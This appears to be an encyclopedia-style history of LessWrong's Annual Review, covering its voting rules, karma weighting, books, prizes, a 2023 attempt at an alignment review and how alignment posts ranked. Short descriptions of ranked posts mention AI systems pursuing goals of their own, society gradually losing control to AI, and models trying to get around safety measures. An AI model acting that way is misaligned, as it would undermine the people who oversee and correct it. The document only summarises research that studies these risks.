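The team also published a separate tally of the votes cast by Alignment Forum users. The most notable difference was in the ranking of Christiano's "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?", which asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain a part pursuing goals of its own. It was in Forum users' top ten of all 75 posts, but was not even among the top ten posts about AI in the full vote. So the wider electorate could seriously underrate a technical post that people closer to the field valued highly.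 But the Forum users were only some of the 59 voters, so a few strong votes could have moved a post a long way.

The Forum's users also did not represent the whole field. When *Reviewing the Review* suggested a separate review for alignment work, perhaps including work published elsewhere, a researcher at CHAI objected. The researcher counted only two people at CHAI, one at OpenAI and one at DeepMind who could reasonably be called part of the Forum. They said it mostly reflected the outlook of MIRI and the rationalist community, and that researchers outside it had different ideas of what counted as progress. They compared the proposal to having biologists decide which physics papers to publish, and feared that newcomers would trust the rankings. Another commenter replied that a community could usefully point its own members to outside work it found valuable, and that people who disagreed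 could respond with arguments. The researcher answered that they had counterarguments but limited time, and that people rarely abandon the first worldview they adopt.

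## How the Annual Review's rules changed up to 2025

The team has run the Review every winter with the same three stages: about two weeks of nominations, a month of reviews and two weeks of voting. Most other rules changed, partly because the site grew. Users wrote about 1,500 posts in 2018, 4,250 in 2021, 6,264 in 2023 and 4,826 in 2024.

| Review | Announcement to results | Posts nominated | Posts in final vote | Voters | Top alignment post |
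|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Dec 2020 – Feb 2021 | | 116 | 88 | "What failure looks like" (1st) |
| 2020 | Dec 2021 – Feb 2022 | 400 | 121 | 211 | "Draft report on AI timelines" (1st) |
| 2021 | Dec 2022 – Feb 2023 | 291 or 452 | 149 | 238 | "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (4th) |
| 2022 | Dec 2023 – Feb 2024 | 339 | 168 | | |
| 2023 | Dec 2024 – Feb 2025 | 662 | 209 | 408 | "AI Control" (1st) |
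| 2024 | Dec 2025 – Feb 2026 | 671 | 196 | 363 | |

The team published two figures for nominations in the 2021 Review. *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023) gives 452, but *The LessWrong 2022 Review: Review Phase* (RobertM, 2023) gives 291. The larger figure probably counts every post with at least one positive vote, and the smaller one only those with the two votes they needed to advance. If so, part of the jump from 339 nominations in the 2022 Review to 662 in the 2023 Review could come from a change in counting.

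Only users with at least 1,000 karma could vote in the first Review, which had 59 voters. The second had 88 voters, 61 of whom had at least 1,000 karma, so nearly all the growth came from users whom the old rule would have excluded.

### Getting on the ballot

For the 2019 Review, anyone who had registered before 1 January 2019 could nominate a post by writing a comment about it. Habryka explained in *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020) that there was a cut-off because the Review was meant to find posts with a long-term effect on people. A regular reader who had never registered could ask the team for permission to nominate and vote. A post needed two nominations to enter the review stage, and then at least one written review to reach the ballot.

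The team dropped written nominations in the 2020 Review because two people would often nominate a post for the obvious reasons, and a third would later repeat those reasons in a review. Users cast preliminary votes instead, and the team published the totals so that reviewers could see which ones seemed too high or too low. At first, a post needed only one positive vote to reach the next stage. Later, as *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023) explained, it needed votes from at least two people. One person who tried the new page found a review more intimidating to write than a nomination.

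The requirement of a written review filtered out many nominated posts, so a post could miss the final vote because nobody had found time to write about it. Between 29% and 33% of nominated posts reached the final vote in the 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2024 Reviews, using the higher figure for 2021. About half did in the 2022 Review, perhaps because the count of 339 nominations left out posts with only one vote.

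The rule also discouraged criticism, because a negative review of an unreviewed post would help it onto the ballot. In the comments on the announcement of the 2024 Review, a user pointed out that a critic's best tactic was to wait until someone else had praised the post, and suggested that critical reviews should not count towards the requirement. A team member replied that any review also put the post back on the front page, where people who had liked it might see it and vote for it, but was not sure that either problem needed solving.

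Supporters also held back from reviewing posts. "Thoughts on Human Models", which argues that the first very capable AI systems might be safer if they did not model people, finished low in the 2019 Review. A colleague of one of its authors, commenting on *2019 Review: Voting Results!* (2021), called it one of the five or so most important LessWrong posts on AI safety of the previous five years. The colleague had not reviewed it because they were short of time, were not an alignment researcher, and felt it was uncouth to say only that a post deserved more votes. They later thought that even a short comment might have started a useful argument. One of the post's authors and a sceptic did have that argument at length, but only in the comments on the results.

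Starting with the 2021 Review, users could also nominate papers and posts from other sites by making a link post, which the team would backdate. The team wanted to know if the best LessWrong post was only the tenth best thing the community had read that year, and it wanted influential ideas from elsewhere to face the same scrutiny as LessWrong posts. It called the change a last-minute experiment that it might reverse, but by the 2024 Review the nominations page had a form for submitting links.

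### How much established users' votes counted

In the 2019 Review, the team kept two tallies, one for users with at least 1,000 karma and one for all users. Habryka imagined giving the higher-karma tally about 70% of the "attention and prominence" when choosing posts for the book. This was a guide for the editors, not a weight applied to votes. The published ranking used only the higher-karma tally and linked to the one for all users.

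The 2020 Review worked the same way, but the winner depended on the tally. "Draft report on AI timelines", an attempt to forecast when AI would transform the world, came first among established users, while microCOVID, a calculator for the risk of catching Covid-19, won by a landslide among all voters. The timelines report also led by a wide margin in a third tally, for Alignment Forum users. Otherwise, the top ten was nearly the same for established users and all voters.

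A reader commenting on *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022) thought it unfair to invite everyone to vote and then leave most of them out of the main table. They suggested counting established users' votes twice as heavily as the rest. If S₁₀₀₀ is a post's score from established users and S_all its score from everyone, the other users contributed S_all − S₁₀₀₀, and the adjusted score is

S₁₀₀₀ + (S_all − S₁₀₀₀)/2 = (S_all + S₁₀₀₀)/2,

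which is just the average of the two tallies. Raemon had been considering a weight of three instead. MicroCOVID came first with either weight. Raemon left the published ranking as it was but suggested extra prize money for both winners.

A formula eventually replaced the separate tallies. In *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025), Raemon wrote that established users' votes had counted three times as much as other users' votes in past years. The published rankings of the 2019 and 2020 Reviews left out other users' votes completely, so the triple weight probably applied to the 2021 and 2022 Reviews.

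Raemon disliked the "arbitrary cliff" at 1,000 karma. It gave more power than he wanted to people who had just reached that level, and too little to those who had shown good judgement for much longer. For the 2023 Review, the team therefore multiplied each vote by the size of the voter's strong vote on ordinary posts. Most long-term users had a multiplier of about 8 or 9, and a few had 14.

The change helped users just below the old threshold most. A vote from someone with 500 karma had counted a third as much as a vote from someone with 1,000, and now counted five-sixths as much. For a user with fewer than 10 karma, the fraction fell from a third to a sixth. The team kept the new rule for the 2024 Review, as RobertM confirmed in *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026). In both years it published only the unmultiplied votes, because the multiplied figures could have revealed who cast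 them. Readers therefore cannot recalculate the ranking from the published votes.

### A simpler ballot

The 2019 ballot still had five labels and an optional stage for adjusting individual votes. It also gained a button that shifted all of a voter's votes to average about zero, much as people had proposed after the first Review. One user found that it lowered each of their votes by 2, so votes that had ranged from −1 to 8 now ranged from −3 to 6.

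In the 2020 Review the team reduced the possible votes to seven: −9, −4, −1, 0, 1, 4 and 9. A 1 meant a post was good, a 4 quite important and a 9 extremely important. Under the same quadratic rule as before, votes of 1, 4 and 9 for or against a post used 1, 10 and 45 of a voter's 500 points. Raemon had doubted that fine-tuning votes was worth everyone's time, and planned to round the previous year's votes to the new values to see whether the results changed much. Votes used the same numbers of points in the 2023 and 2024 Reviews.

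Voters could now exceed the 500-point budget, but doing so shrank their votes. According to *2020 Review: Final Voting* (2022), the software divides the cost of every vote by the same factor to bring the total back to 500, then converts each reduced cost back into a vote. For example, a voter who gives 20 posts a 9 spends 900 points, or 45 per post. Dividing by 1.8 leaves 25 points per post, which buys a vote of about 6.6. A voter who gives only 11 posts a 9 spends 495 points, so those votes count in full.

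Voting −1 on every post one did not support still took few points. A voter calculated that doing this to all 122 posts on the 2020 ballot would use 122 points and leave 378 for other votes. If the smallest negative vote had been −2, the same tactic would have left only 134. Pace mentioned the tactic again in *Voting Results for the 2022 Review* (2024). He thought it gave little advantage but could explain why nearly every post had a few small negative votes.

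The budget hardly mattered for most voters. Only 161 of the 408 people who voted in the 2023 Review cast the six votes the team asked for, and only 135 of 363 did so in the 2024 Review. Anyone who votes on five posts or fewer can give them all a 9 and spend at most 225 of the 500 points. Quadratic costs are supposed to make people choose between their favourites, but about 60% of voters had no need to. During the 2024 Review, a user complained that only very active people could spend all 500 points, and that this gave them more power.

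### From printed books to a web page

At first the vote was mainly a way to choose the contents of a book. The team printed roughly 4,000 sets of the best posts of 2018 and sold almost all of them, apart from more than 300 left in Australia, where it had sent far too many. *The Engines of Cognition*, with 59 essays from 2019, followed in December 2021, and *The Carving of Reality*, with posts from 2020, came out in August 2023.

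The team filled the books by going down the ranking until it ran out of room, skipping posts that did not suit print. This made it awkward to vote for valuable work that was tedious to read or far too long. From the 2020 Review, the team asked people to judge a post's importance as an intellectual contribution, whether or not it belonged in a book. By the end of 2022, the team doubted that the books were worth the work. It still hoped to produce at least one smaller volume from 2021, but LessWrong's page about the Annual Review, last edited in January 2026, lists no book for 2021 or any later year.

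Prizes grew for a time. The team offered $2,000 for top posts and up to $2,000 for reviews and nominations in the 2019 Review, then $10,000 for posts alone in the next Review. It also added donation buttons to the 2020 results and promised to match up to $5,000 of what readers gave. Raemon wanted to help authors move from writing as a hobby to writing for pay. He had worried that readers would mostly reward tribal or political writing, but thought they would choose better when comparing a whole year's posts. The money went into a shared pool, which moderators distributed with the donors' preferences in mind. One donor deliberately picked posts outside the top 15 that had changed their plans, and gave $50 for an article on indoor lighting that had led them to buy a lot of lamps.

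From February 2024, the 50 best posts of each year had artwork on their own pages and were collected by category on what is now the Best of LessWrong page. The team also let people bet in prediction markets on which new posts would do well in a future Review. It wanted the Review to be noticeable all year, not just for two months each winter. One reader found the giant images distracting and worried that people would read posts because they looked good.

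The team had also hoped that authors would correct their posts in response to reviews. At least three people substantially rewrote theirs after the first Review, but two of them worked for LessWrong. *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*, the team's appeal for more criticism in early 2026, explained that people often disagreed about what counted as an error. The team therefore decided to show readers the disagreement. The opening line of a review with at least 10 karma can appear beside the winning post. "AI Control", the winner of the 2023 Review, appears with an objection by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, who had written a post against that kind of research.

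### The attempt at an alignment review

In January 2023, halfway through the 2021 Review, the team tried to use the process to learn how a proper review of alignment research might work. Several researchers had said in conversation that the field needed one. The organiser had hesitated to create anything official, because the field had no shared standards of quality and there was too little time to run it well. But the Annual Review already had suitable software, and many of its voters worked on alignment, so the organiser's post, *Review AI Alignment posts* (2023), asked researchers to review some of the 88 nominated alignment posts, starting with the ten that Forum voters had ranked highest.

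Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher, was not optimistic. He thought much alignment writing was conceptually confused or stated its points without arguing for them. Reviewers would need better judgement than the authors to fix this, and he did not expect them to have it. He predicted that they would repeat old disagreements about whether a line of work was worth doing. He thought a useful review would examine the details to help readers decide how far to trust the evidence. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, agreed with him.

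A member of the LessWrong team found this self-defeating, since people who complained about the quality of the field's writing presumably believed they could judge it better. The team member also doubted that Shah's criticisms applied to most of the leading posts, such as "Eliciting Latent Knowledge", a report by the Alignment Research Center on getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, and thought that if a highly ranked post was controversial, it would help if reviewers said so. Shah answered that everyone already knew the field was divided. He did review work in detail, but this was usually papers, and he sent his comments to authors privately. Writing them for the public would take perhaps ten times as long.

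Shah objected to the reviews he expected to get, and the timing strengthened his objection. The team member conceded that detailed reviews might be more useful soon after publication, with broader assessments left until two years later. The annual process begins at least eleven months after a post appears, so it is poorly suited to detailed reviews.

Others wanted something closer to academic publishing. One commenter proposed a journal that would pay for careful reviews, reject unsuitable papers within about a week and return first reviews within two weeks. They said four months was considered good at existing venues. In a reply under the same post, the organiser admitted neglecting the design of the Alignment Forum "for quite a while". According to another comment under the post, people had suggested journals and conferences before, but none of these ideas had been carried out. In a separate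 experiment, described in *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret reviewed posts from the forum to find out what peer review for alignment would look like.

The call did not lead to a permanent alignment review. LessWrong's list of posts about the Annual Review includes no alignment review for 2022, 2023 or 2024. In those Reviews, alignment research continued to compete with posts on all other topics. The journal that MacKinlay and Riedel announced in 2026 is much closer to the commenter's proposal.

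### How alignment posts did

Alignment posts ranked highly without a separate contest. They took the first three places in the 2019 Review, led by Christiano's "What failure looks like", which describes how society could gradually lose control to AI systems. In the 2021 Review, the top three posts were about reasoning and social life, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" came fourth. The top six posts in the preliminary vote of the 2022 Review were all about AI, and Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" came first.

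By the 2023 Review, about half of the top 50 posts were about AI. "AI Control", which tests safety measures meant to work even if a model is trying to get around them, was the only technical research in the top ten. The other AI posts in the top ten were a public statement on extinction risk, Yudkowsky's call to shut down AI development, and a discussion of when advanced AI would arrive. Five research posts finished between 14th and 19th, including work on steering a language model by changing its internal activations. "Towards Monosemanticity", a paper on finding interpretable features inside a language model, was 74th. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI and philosophy, won the 2024 Review and had six posts in the top 50.

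### Whether the team thought it worthwhile

After the 2019 Review, Habryka trusted its ranking much more than a list sorted by karma. He saw little correlation between the two in either of the first two years. He considered this an important check that the Review was worth the effort, since a ranking that matched karma would add almost nothing. But random votes would also show little correlation with karma, so the check doesn't show that the voters judged well.

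When RobertM opened the latest Review in December 2025, the team was still arguing every year about its value. In *The 2024 LessWrong Review*, under the heading "Are we full of bullshit?", he counted himself among the team's more sceptical members and wrote that they always decided the Review was worth doing, or at least got tired of arguing. He justified it by arguing that experiments can settle few of the questions people discuss on LessWrong, so the site needs another way to check whether ideas that once excited everyone still make sense.

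One commenter thought the Review was badly designed for that purpose, because it was meant to find the best posts rather than to prove popular ones wrong. They suggested an "anti-review" of posts that were widely loved but turned out to be false or hopelessly confused. Another commenter replied that people could already find these by comparing the posts with the most karma to the Review's results. A few weeks later, the team extended the discussion phase because the leading posts had not received enough thorough criticism.
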